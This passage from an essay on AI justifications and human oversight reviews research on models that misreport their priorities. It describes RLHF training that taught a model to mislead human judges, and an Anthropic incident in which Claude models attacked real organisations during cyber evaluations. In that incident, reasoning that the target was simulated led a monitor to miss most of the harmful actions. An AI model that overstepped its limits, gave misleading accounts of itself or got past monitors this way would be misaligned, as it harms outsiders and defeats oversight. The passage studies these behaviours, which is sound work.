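Much of the evidence on language models looks like error. Misstating how much Macbeth cared about ceilings had no obvious benefit for GPT-4o, and training it to report correctly improved its reports. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, found that Anthropic's model Claude rated applicants' foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although its decisions relied on this less than it claimed. A system trying to look good would have understated its reliance. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their income predictions were no more misleading about the effects of race, sex or age than about those of other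 features. The explanations were more misleading about education and occupation, which are respectable grounds for predicting income.

A model can also know what influences its answers and leave it out of its explanations without any intention to deceive. Cheah and colleagues trained some models only to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models learned to do this well but still tended not to mention those insertions when explaining their decisions.

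A false explanation can fall between honest error and deceit. If people reward explanations for sounding convincing, training will favour convincing explanations, including false ones, even if no person or machine aims to mislead. Cheah and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier training method, which rewarded a model when its explanation led another model to the correct answer. This reward encourages the model to make a good case for the answer, regardless of how the model reached it.

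Whether a model is hiding its priorities or misreporting them by mistake affects the remedy more than the immediate harm. Training on correct reports helped GPT-4o because the researchers knew the right weights and the model had no reason to resist. A model hiding its priorities might report them accurately whenever it expected someone to check. Mayne and colleagues say it is still an open question how explanations in ordinary settings relate to those from a model that is trying to obscure its reasoning.

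Even an accurate report may not come from observing the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that models like Plunkett and colleagues' may be repeating stored knowledge about their own preferences. Such reports would be good enough for learning a robot's usual priorities, but they would not help explain its choice on the one evening when something unusual, such as a visitor's remark, changed it.

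### What a stated reason commits the speaker to

The best defence of stated reasons is that they can be publicly shown to be wrong. An observer who keeps a record of them can check them against the system's later choices, which is impossible if a machine drives straight on with no stated reason. GPT-5.2's second answer was so damaging because its stated position was that it would not take active measures.

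Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its answer to a similar question. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, about matters such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Five other models saw a tested model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, first without its explanation and then with it. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, removing between 11% and 37% of the errors. This reduction was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger than with explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. So the explanations contained some information about the particular model that a plausible argument for the same answer would not have provided. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong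 answer.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested models that said they had rejected an option because its description lacked a certain fact. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. One model said it had rejected a film because the description didn't mention the director's death, then chose the film once the description gave a date for it. In the main set of 387 cases, supplying the missing fact changed choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence (odds ratio 3.57). The same comparison gave no clear result with three other models, or with six options instead of four. Even irrelevant sentences had more effect when added to the option the model had mentioned than to one it had not, so some of the changes were unrelated to the stated reason.

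The more a reason rules out, the more it commits the speaker to. The lenient robot's statement that "stealing an item is worse than failing to bring one" still describes its priorities accurately after it has stolen a pack of two. Its owner cannot accuse it of inconsistency, because the statement never covered that case.

Successful prediction can also be falsely reassuring. The fairwashed accounts correctly predicted more than nine decisions in ten for most of the data sets, including decisions about new people, and still hid at least half of the unfairness. A high average is little help in judging the particular cases in which someone is wronged. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is also an average and may not give enough assurance where safety is at stake. It was lowest for moral dilemmas, which resemble norm conflicts more than medical diagnoses do. Explanations removed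 only 6% of the predictors' errors on the dilemmas, compared with 43% for diabetes.

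## Do persuasive justifications weaken human oversight?

Suppose the company that supplies the care robots employs an overseer to review their choices. She reads what each robot did, along with any justification it gave, and flags the choices that look wrong. An engineer then examines the priorities behind each flagged choice. Persuasive justifications could undermine this arrangement in four steps:

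1. The overseer has a robot's priorities examined mainly when she disapproves of something it did.
2. A justification lowers her disapproval.
3. It lowers her disapproval of choices that come from flawed priorities about as much as it does for sound ones.
4. She therefore flags fewer of the flawed choices, and the priorities behind them survive.

The argument depends most on the third step. If justifications reassured the overseer only about sound choices, she would raise fewer false alarms and miss nothing. Researchers who study how people use AI advice ask a parallel question about "appropriate reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

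### An example with 100 choices

In an example with invented numbers, an overseer reviews 100 choices, 20 of which come from flawed priorities. Without justifications, she flags 80% of the flawed choices and 30% of the sound ones. With persuasive justifications, she flags 50% and 10%.

| | Without justifications | With justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed choices flagged (out of 20) | 16 | 10 |
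| Sound choices flagged (out of 80) | 24 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 56% |
| Choices judged correctly (out of 100) | 72 | 82 |
| Flawed choices missed | 4 | 10 |

With the justifications, the manager misses ten flawed choices instead of four. She would still conclude that the justifications had helped if she checked only how often her flags were right or how many choices she judged correctly.

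Whether the justifications protected flawed choices more than sound ones also depends on how we measure the drop in disapproval. Flags fell by more percentage points for flawed choices (30, compared with 20 for sound ones), but by a larger proportion for sound choices (two thirds, compared with three eighths for flawed ones).

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgments, offers a better comparison. It assumes that every choice arouses some degree of suspicion and that the overseer flags a choice when her suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for sound choices and another, shifted upwards, for flawed ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, measures how well she tells the choices apart:

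d′ = z(share of flawed choices flagged) − z(share of sound choices flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Without justifications, d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.3), or about 1.4. With them, it is z(0.5) − z(0.1), or about 1.3. The justifications make the overseer more reluctant to flag anything, but no better at telling flawed choices from sound ones.

The justifications prevent 16 needless flags but add 6 missed flaws, so they do harm overall if a missed flaw is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless flag. It might well be that bad when a robot discloses people's diagnoses, but not when it vacuums rooms in an inconvenient order.

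Justifications can help when engineers have limited time. If they can examine only 20 choices, and pick 20 of the 40 flagged without justifications at random, they will find about 8 flawed ones. With justifications, they can examine all 18 flagged choices and find 10. But the overseer could get much the same benefit without justifications by flagging only the choices that bother her most. She would then be setting the threshold herself, and she could lower it again if the company hired more engineers.

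The same flawed priorities may also produce many bad choices, and the overseer might expose those priorities by flagging just one. If there are three bad choices and she judges each independently, her chance of missing all three is 0.8% without justifications and 12.5% with them. But a robot with fixed priorities is likely to give much the same justification each time. If that justification persuades her once, it may persuade her again, so her chance of missing all three could be close to 50%.

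### Do people reject bad advice more readily than good?

A recent experiment on AI advice produced a pattern like the one in the example. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time, as judged by three car experts. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

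In this experiment, rejecting advice corresponds to flagging a choice. The table compares the group that saw only the overall advice with the group that saw everything.

| Per 100 judgments | Advice only | Advice, explanations and separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Right advice rejected | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 31% | 34% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14.1 | 16.1 |
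| Correct final decisions | 61.8 | 66.9 |

As in the invented example, people's objections were more often right and their overall accuracy rose, but they let more errors through. But the changes were much smaller than in the example, and not all of them were statistically significant. Acceptance of correct advice clearly differed among the four groups (p = .0008), while rejection of wrong advice did not differ detectably (p = .218).

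Explanations alone raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. So the experiment gives no sign that explanations helped people catch errors, but it doesn't establish that they made people miss more of them. There is stronger evidence that the separate assessments did, since they reduced rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = .040).

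The separate assessments had this effect because people treated agreement between them as confirmation. Mishra and colleagues made the advice right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants still followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, and seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. A robot that cites two norms in favour of what it did might gain undeserved credibility in the same way.

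Earlier research found a similar effect with much weaker AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a language classifier advised people as they judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Explaining only the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, people given explanations were not significantly more accurate than people shown only the classifier's confidence.

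Other evidence is more encouraging. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants said they took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the system's decision was unreliable. But participants who used the explanations more also reported relying more on the AI (r = .26), while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and people who already trusted the AI may have turned to its explanations for that reason.

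The shopping robot that ranked its errand above the ban on theft gave an answer with no fallacies, so looking for fallacies would not reveal the error. The overseer has to notice that the ranking itself is wrong.

An overseer who likes the outcome may not look at the ranking at all. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less. If she is glad that the care robot helped the neighbour, she has little reason to ask what it would have done with three more people in the room.

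### When training rewards persuasion

A machine's justifications could also become more persuasive if developers train it on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for such training. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train a language model to earn high scores from it.

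In one test, a language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. People then had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was correct. Training the model with RLHF barely improved its accuracy, but people approved its answers more often. When the reward model had learned from people's ratings of such arguments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, among other methods. In a similar test on computer programs, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

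Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. The training code also cut the stories so short that the language model lacked the information it needed for about 86% to 88% of the questions. This left it little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they gave both models enough of the story and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original effect disappeared.

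They reran only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. But they dispute that the 2024 experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

The faulty experiment is still a useful warning, because an overseer can end up in the same position as its reward model. If she reads a robot's justification but cannot see the robot's weights or other choices, she can judge only whether the justification sounds right, and training the robot on her approval would reward it only for sounding right. This is an inference from language models, and Wen and colleagues did not test robots or moral justifications.

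### Are people better at judging arguments than at making them?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a reason to be more hopeful about human overseers. They argue that people are biased and undemanding when they produce arguments for their own views, but better at judging the arguments of others. The volunteers who defended the opposite of their own questionnaire answers were producing arguments, whereas an overseer judges a machine's arguments, which on this view is the task people do better.

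In an ordinary debate, an opponent can supply the facts that a speaker leaves out. The owner of the robot that bought a watch to earn a commission was in a worse position, however, because she heard only the robot's side. She could not have learned of the commission by judging its argument more carefully.

An opposing argument can help people reject a machine's wrong recommendations. In the pilot study for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the classifier's explanations increased people's acceptance of wrong recommendations, but the effect was weaker when the explanations also highlighted words that supported the other answer. The researchers suggest that the added highlights made people consider the alternative. With only one side highlighted, someone could read a review's positive opening and overlook its negative ending.

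In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested opposing arguments on difficult questions outside most people's knowledge. They had 192 people answer the questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half the participants read arguments by GPT-4 for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

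The questions GPT-4 got wrong matter most to an overseer looking for flaws. These questions made up only a quarter of the total, so even a worthwhile improvement on them would raise the overall score only slightly. But opposing arguments could also make an overseer doubt sound choices, and she would have to decide whether the improvement justified the extra false alarms.

When people hear from only one advocate, a more skilful advocate can make their judgments less accurate. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues in which one AI argued for an answer that might be right or wrong. Judges agreed with stronger AIs more often and were less accurate as a result. Doing their own research may not protect people either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers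 were wrong.

Overseers of robots have one advantage over these participants. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of people working with language models, they concluded that it probably succeeded partly because people had knowledge the models lacked. An advantage in knowledge shrinks as models learn more facts. But the daughter doesn't need specialist knowledge to have a view on whether a neighbour should learn her mother's diagnosis, and being good at answering factual questions gives a robot no special authority over her on that matter.

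### A mistaken belief that did not justify the conduct

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which reviewers had to decide how much a machine's stated reasons excused its actions. Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could carry out cyberattacks. In each test, the model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access. A configuration error gave the models access, and in four incidents they broke into the systems of real organisations.

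The incident that worried Anthropic most involved the model Claude Mythos 5, which released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. The reasoning included an early statement that the plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, followed by the conclusion that this was not the real internet.

If Mythos 5 acted on the belief that everything was simulated, that belief helps to explain its conduct, because attacking a simulated target was its assigned task and would have harmed nobody. But the belief was false, and the organisations had not agreed to take part. The belief could excuse the conduct, or justify it on the perspectivist view, only if the mistake was reasonable.

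Anthropic's judgment of that question changed within six weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the incidents then known as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning one in the models' own aims or judgment. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated, but that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour "regardless of what it believed". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledged two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment called them biased reasoning and recklessness, and admitted that the July report should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on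 what Claude said it believed.

The September reviewers tested whether the belief was reasonable by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly recognised signs of the real internet only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. The model could read the evidence correctly, but it did not do so while pursuing the task.

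They also tested whether the belief had caused the conduct, using a version of the asparagus test. They edited the record of the incident to make signs of a real system more obvious, then let Mythos 5 continue from that point. Just before it committed to its plan, the edits increased how often it reasoned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went on to act outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the edits. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live reliably stopped it from carrying out its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the replays.

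Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation had some influence, but much less than its reasoning suggested. If the belief had been decisive, growing doubt about it should have made the model more cautious. The tests suggest that the model put finishing its task ahead of avoiding possible harm to outsiders, and its talk of a simulation obscured that priority.

The model may also have kept going because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Its stated reasons did not include this influence.

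Beliefs mattered more in two of the other incidents. An internal research model eventually stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When the reviewers replayed that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. It stopped in every replay when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when they inserted a statement that the situation was simulated.

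Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise authorised the attack. Further signs that the company was real made no difference, while a notice that access was not permitted greatly reduced the attacks. Its belief that it was authorised helps explain what it did. But it had hardly questioned that belief, and Anthropic judged its conduct reckless. When the reviewers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

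Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Readings of Mythos 5's internal activity weakly suggested that it had doubts it did not express. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for a separate investigation.

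The case gives two pieces of evidence that stated reasons can weaken oversight. One is that the July report was lenient and relied on what the models had written about their surroundings. But Anthropic attributes the limits of that first analysis to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and we can't separate the effects of haste and persuasion from a single case.

One experiment tested an automated monitor, a language model that reads records of other models' actions and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning described a simulated world, which had persuaded the monitor that the actions were permitted.

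This is a large effect on bad conduct, but it doesn't settle the third step of the argument. The overseer was a machine, and Anthropic does not report how often the monitor would flag harmless actions without the reasoning. If it flagged half of those too, removing the reasoning would have made it flag more actions without making it better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. Stated reasons can also help a monitor. The same monitor caught the internal research model, but would probably have missed it if the model had not written about the harm it had caused.

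### How much of the argument applies to robots?

Research on robots directly supports the second step of the argument. Phillips and Malle found that justifications lowered people's moral disapproval of a robot that broke a norm. The other steps are largely inferences for robots.

A test of the third step would compare justifications for choices based on sound priorities with equally polished justifications for choices based on flawed ones. The studies of car prices and exam questions made that kind of comparison for advice, but the studies of robots did not. The closest robot study is the military game by Kox and colleagues, in which people thought a robot less benevolent after it said it had put speed above their safety. People can evidently react against a bad priority when a justification reveals it. But the care robot's sentence about emergencies does not reveal how much privacy the robot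 would give up.

The first step, that disapproval prompts correction, is plausible, but these studies didn't test it. They measured blame, trust or willingness to work with a robot again, and let nobody change the robot's priorities. Correction can also begin without the overseer's disapproval, for example if a company inspects every fiftieth choice or the resident herself complains that a neighbour now knows about her diabetes.

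The fourth step, that flawed priorities survive, would take longer to test. Researchers would have to follow overseers for weeks or months and compare how long bad priorities lasted with and without justifications. Anthropic's case at least shows that a lenient first judgment can be revised, although doing so required replays of the incidents and access to the models.

Robots differ from AI advisers in ways that could make the problem smaller or larger. Other people can often see what a robot does, so the overseer need not rely on the robot's own account to learn that it disclosed a diagnosis or blocked a pavement. But nobody can look up the right weights for confidentiality and for help in an emergency, the way they can check an exam answer or ask an expert to estimate a car's price. If a justification wrongly reassures an overseer about those weights, she may never find out.

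## What should an overseer ask for besides a justification?

An overseer who reads only a robot's justification has to trust that the norms it cites produced the choice and that the priorities behind it are acceptable. She could instead ask for two separate reports, a causal record and a normative case. The causal record is a causal explanation of the choice in a form someone else can check. The normative case is an argument that the choice was acceptable, including the standard it relies on and a reply to the best objection.

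### Two reports on one shopping trip

Suppose the honest shopping robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch. Its causal record might read as follows:

- **Norms applied:** never leave with unpaid goods (priority 1); leave with as many of the wanted items as possible (priority 0).
- **Weights:** irrelevant here, because the priorities differ.
- **Alternatives:** buying either item means no thefts and one missing item. The best plan for bringing both means one theft and nothing missing.
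- **What settled the choice:** the priority of the theft rule excluded bringing both. The rules did not favour the glasses over the watch, and the planner took the first plan it found.

The normative case for the same choice might read:

- **Standard:** taking a shopkeeper's goods is worse than leaving an errand unfinished.
- **Who set it:** the designers, following the law on theft.
- **Best objection:** the ranking is absolute, so the robot would also refuse to take an adrenaline injector for a dying owner.
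- **Reply:** the robot is for ordinary errands, and it calls an ambulance in an emergency.

The robot can produce the record because its planner already computes nearly everything in it. The people who chose the robot's ranking have to write the normative case, because the robot can only restate that ranking. They need to write one case for each ranking, not for each choice, ideally before the robot goes into use, when they have no particular breach to defend.

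The two reports should be separate, even though one well-written text could cover all these points and a busy overseer might prefer it, because either report can fail without the other. The ministers who taxed sugary drinks for the sake of their shares had a good normative case but would have filed a false causal record. The shopping robot with reversed priorities would file an accurate record, but nobody could write a decent normative case for its choices. In a single text, a good normative argument can make the causal claims seem more credible, as happens with everyday reason explanations.

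The two reports also need different incentives. People who write a normative case are supposed to persuade with good arguments. If developers revise a combined text until overseers approve of it, they have an incentive to make the causal statements persuasive too.

What counts as a good explanation also depends on who is asking. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) gives the example of someone asking why a car is red. "It reflects light of about 625 to 740 nanometres" suits a physics lesson, and "the dealer had no other colour" suits a chat about the owner's surprising choice. On their account, a reason explains something only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. The first two conditions are reasons to write separate reports, since an engineer correcting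 the weights needs different information from a daughter deciding whether to complain. The third is too lenient for a causal record, because a fairwashed account that matches nine decisions in ten is approximately true, but the tenth may be the one that matters. A simplified record should therefore include how often, and in which cases, it differs from the system's behaviour.

### Deleting the cited norm

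The overseer can run the asparagus test on any norm in the record by deleting that norm and having the robot plan again. Without the theft rule, the shopping robot has only its errand to consider, so it leaves with both items and pays for at most one. This differs from what it chose with the rule in place, so the rule affected the original choice.

Suppose the robot has a third rule, against being rude to shopkeepers, which ranks below the shopping rule. The robot tells its owner that it left the watch behind because taking it would have been rude. If the overseer deletes the politeness rule, the robot still leaves the watch because of the theft rule. If she deletes the theft rule instead, the robot takes the watch even though doing so is rude, so the politeness rule had no effect on its choice.

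If politeness ranks above the shopping rule, either rule alone is enough to keep the watch in the shop, so the overseer has to delete both to change the choice. With 20 rules, there are 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, possible combinations to delete. She could test each rule alone and each pair in 210 runs, which would miss only cases where the choice changes only if three or more rules are deleted together.

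She also has to delete norms that the robot didn't cite. The robot that bought a watch to earn its manufacturer a commission cited two rules, and both would pass this test. Only deleting the commission rule would expose its influence, and she can't delete a rule she doesn't know about, so the record has to list every norm in force. Even with that rule deleted, the robot might buy the watch again, because the two purchases then tie and the planner has to pick one. She should therefore compare the scores of the alternatives as well as the final choice.

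A norm that passes the deletion test made a difference to one choice in the planner's model of one shop, but it may still be a bad norm. The test also doesn't show how much the norm weighs, or whether the machine did what its planner chose. For example, the care robot's planner could pass every deletion test even if a faulty speech unit read out the medical record that evening.

### Changing the stakes

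To find out how much a norm weighs, the overseer can keep the norms fixed and raise the stakes until the robot's choice changes. For robots that trade thefts against missing items, she can offer larger and larger sealed packs. The lenient robot steals a pack of two, while the strict one steals a pack only if it has more than 100 items.

She can double the pack size each time instead of trying every size. The strict robot refuses at 64 items and steals at 128, so this takes eight trials. Six more, each halving the remaining range, show where it switches from refusing to stealing, to within one item. For the care robot, she can add listeners to the room until it withholds the diagnosis, which happens at four.

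A switching point is easier to judge than a pair of weights. Few people would have a view on whether 1.5 is the right weight for a theft, but many would object to a robot that steals a pack rather than return without two items.

Some robots never switch, and an overseer who stopped at 128 items could not tell the honest shopping robot's strict ranking from a very large weight. She may also be varying the wrong thing. Bigger packs would never bring up the case of the adrenaline injector, where a failure to switch is alarming. The check can find such a case only if somebody thinks to try it, and it cannot determine where the robot ought to switch.

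### Asking someone else about the ranking

Someone other than the robot, and preferably other than its manufacturer, has to judge whether the ranking and the switching points are acceptable. The overseer can describe both to a panel in plain words and ask for its judgment. The panel should include people whom the robot's choices might harm, such as shopkeepers, because the robot's owner may gain from a theft.

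An overseer would be prudent to collect the panel's first verdicts before anyone reads the justification, because Anthropic's automated monitor flagged far fewer of Claude Mythos 5's harmful actions when it could read the model's reasoning. The judges can then read the justification and say whether it changed their minds. If an argument persuades judges who had objected, the overseer can examine that argument closely.

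The panel is necessary because the shopping robot with reversed priorities would pass the other two checks, and only the panel would reject it. Deleting the robot's shopping rule changes its choice, so the rule it cites did matter. Raising the number of thefts would show that it steals as often as the errand requires, which matches its record.

A panel can be wrong, since whole communities have approved of terrible rankings. Its members can judge only the cases put to them, and they depend on the other checks. If the record is false, they will be approving a ranking that the robot doesn't have.

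### When there are no weights to list

A robot that learned its behaviour from rewards has no theft rule to delete, but an overseer can still change the stakes and observe its choices. Researchers have used this method to estimate how much weight a language model gives to different considerations. However, a learned policy may not switch at a single pack size. It might steal a pack of three and leave a pack of four because the second box is a different colour, so the overseer can be less confident about sizes she has not tried.

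The record also has to go back further, to how the system came to have its priorities. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines a competent applicant, Nora, whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Her "why" could be asking any of five things:

1. Which of her features caused the rejection?
2. Which features were correlated with it?
3. Which statistical assumptions and objectives in training contributed to it?
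4. What part did the training data play?
5. Which of her features could the system represent as numbers at all?

Most methods for explaining such systems answer only the first two questions. They might reveal that Nora was rejected for leaving earlier jobs quickly, but not that the company had defined a good employee as one who stays a long time, because turnover is expensive. Kasirzadeh argues that debating whether an algorithm's use is justified requires answers to the later questions too. Even complete answers would belong in the causal record, and the company would still have to make a normative case for its definition of a good employee.

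Researchers can also look inside the network, but they have become less ambitious about explaining it completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand its models by breaking them into comprehensible parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted its focus over the past year towards research that can help safety work now or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes a similar shift by a Google DeepMind team.

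One of Lindsey's reasons is that the models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, an overseer who relies on a model's own account may therefore see less of what produced its choices.

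One way around this is to translate the model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. The first turns a snapshot of the original model's activity, a long list of numbers, into an English description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

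A fluent description may mix real information with invention, because training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings by independent methods. An overseer would also need to know whether what the description mentions affected the choice. A robot might represent the resident's privacy while deciding but give it no weight, so an experimenter would have to run the deletion check on the internal state itself.

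Other tools read out single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. It averages measurements over many positions in text, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the result. An improved version sorts the model's activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, this version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although they present the work as preliminary. A lens of this kind might show that "confidentiality" was active when the care robot spoke, but it would not give the overseer a 3 or a 10.

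Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons, the small units that make up a network, can be understood individually, and that researchers misread famous apparent counterexamples, such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If this working hypothesis is right, researchers can study networks directly instead of first training a second model to untangle them. They would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine to give one norm priority over another.

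For now, the causal record of a learned system can only be an estimate. It could list the switching points that testers found, the range they did not test, any internal evidence, and whether altering the internal state changed the choice. Lindsey reports that tools for translating a model's activity already support monitors at Anthropic but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These limits are a good reason to keep the norms in a separate, readable module when a mistake about priorities would be serious.

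### What European law asks for

European law already gives some people a right to part of a causal record. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the case of Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what that meant in practice.

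The Court answered on 27 February 2025 that the company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which means reporting a switching point. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

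This duty requires the company to answer the causal question. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually applied", the company may not, at least in law, substitute a respectable account composed afterwards. The Court wants the customer to be able to understand and challenge the decision, but the duty does not oblige the company to argue that its principles are good. The customer can use the explanation to object, but she has to supply her own standard for judging the decision.

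Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act creates a related right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". An explanation of the system's role is causal. The "main elements" could include the organisation's grounds, which would be the start of a justification, but the wording does not require the organisation to show that those grounds were good enough.

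Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify high-risk systems and set their makers' duties, but it did not postpone Article 86. For the systems that Article 86 covers, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, the article's practical effect is uncertain, because the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk and the rules that define high-risk systems do not yet apply.

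The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a private employer rejects an applicant in 2028 based on the output of a screening program sold in 2026, she may therefore have no claim under Article 86, though she may have one under the GDPR. The care robot's resident probably has no claim under Article 86 either, because home care does not clearly fall within the listed areas and no organisation took a decision based on what the robot said.

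Official overseers have stronger powers. For the AI systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can now order companies to explain the systems and give it access to them. It can also inspect premises, question staff, and seek fines for misleading answers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes this as a significant expansion of the Office's role. An official with access to a system can run a deletion test on it, which a customer with only a letter of explanation cannot do.

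### The case for a duty to justify

Several scholars think that people should get a justification as well. The GDPR's principles already require the use of personal data to be lawful, fair and accurate, among other things, so Gianclaudio Malgieri (2021) argues in *"Just" Algorithms* that those who make automated decisions should have to show that the decisions meet these standards.

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer (2021) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that explanation is useful but cannot make a high-stakes system legitimate. They pair justification with contestation. For them, a justification must refer to a standard outside the system, and a person contests a decision by appealing to such a standard. The customer in Austria lacked a way to make this kind of challenge, which would have required an answer on the merits.

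In *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021), Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose that developers publish the goal a system serves, how they measure success, and evidence of how well the system does by that measure. Drawing on Rawls's idea of procedural justice, they argue that if the goal and the degree of success are justifiable and people use the system consistently, each decision is justified, even one based on a wrong prediction.

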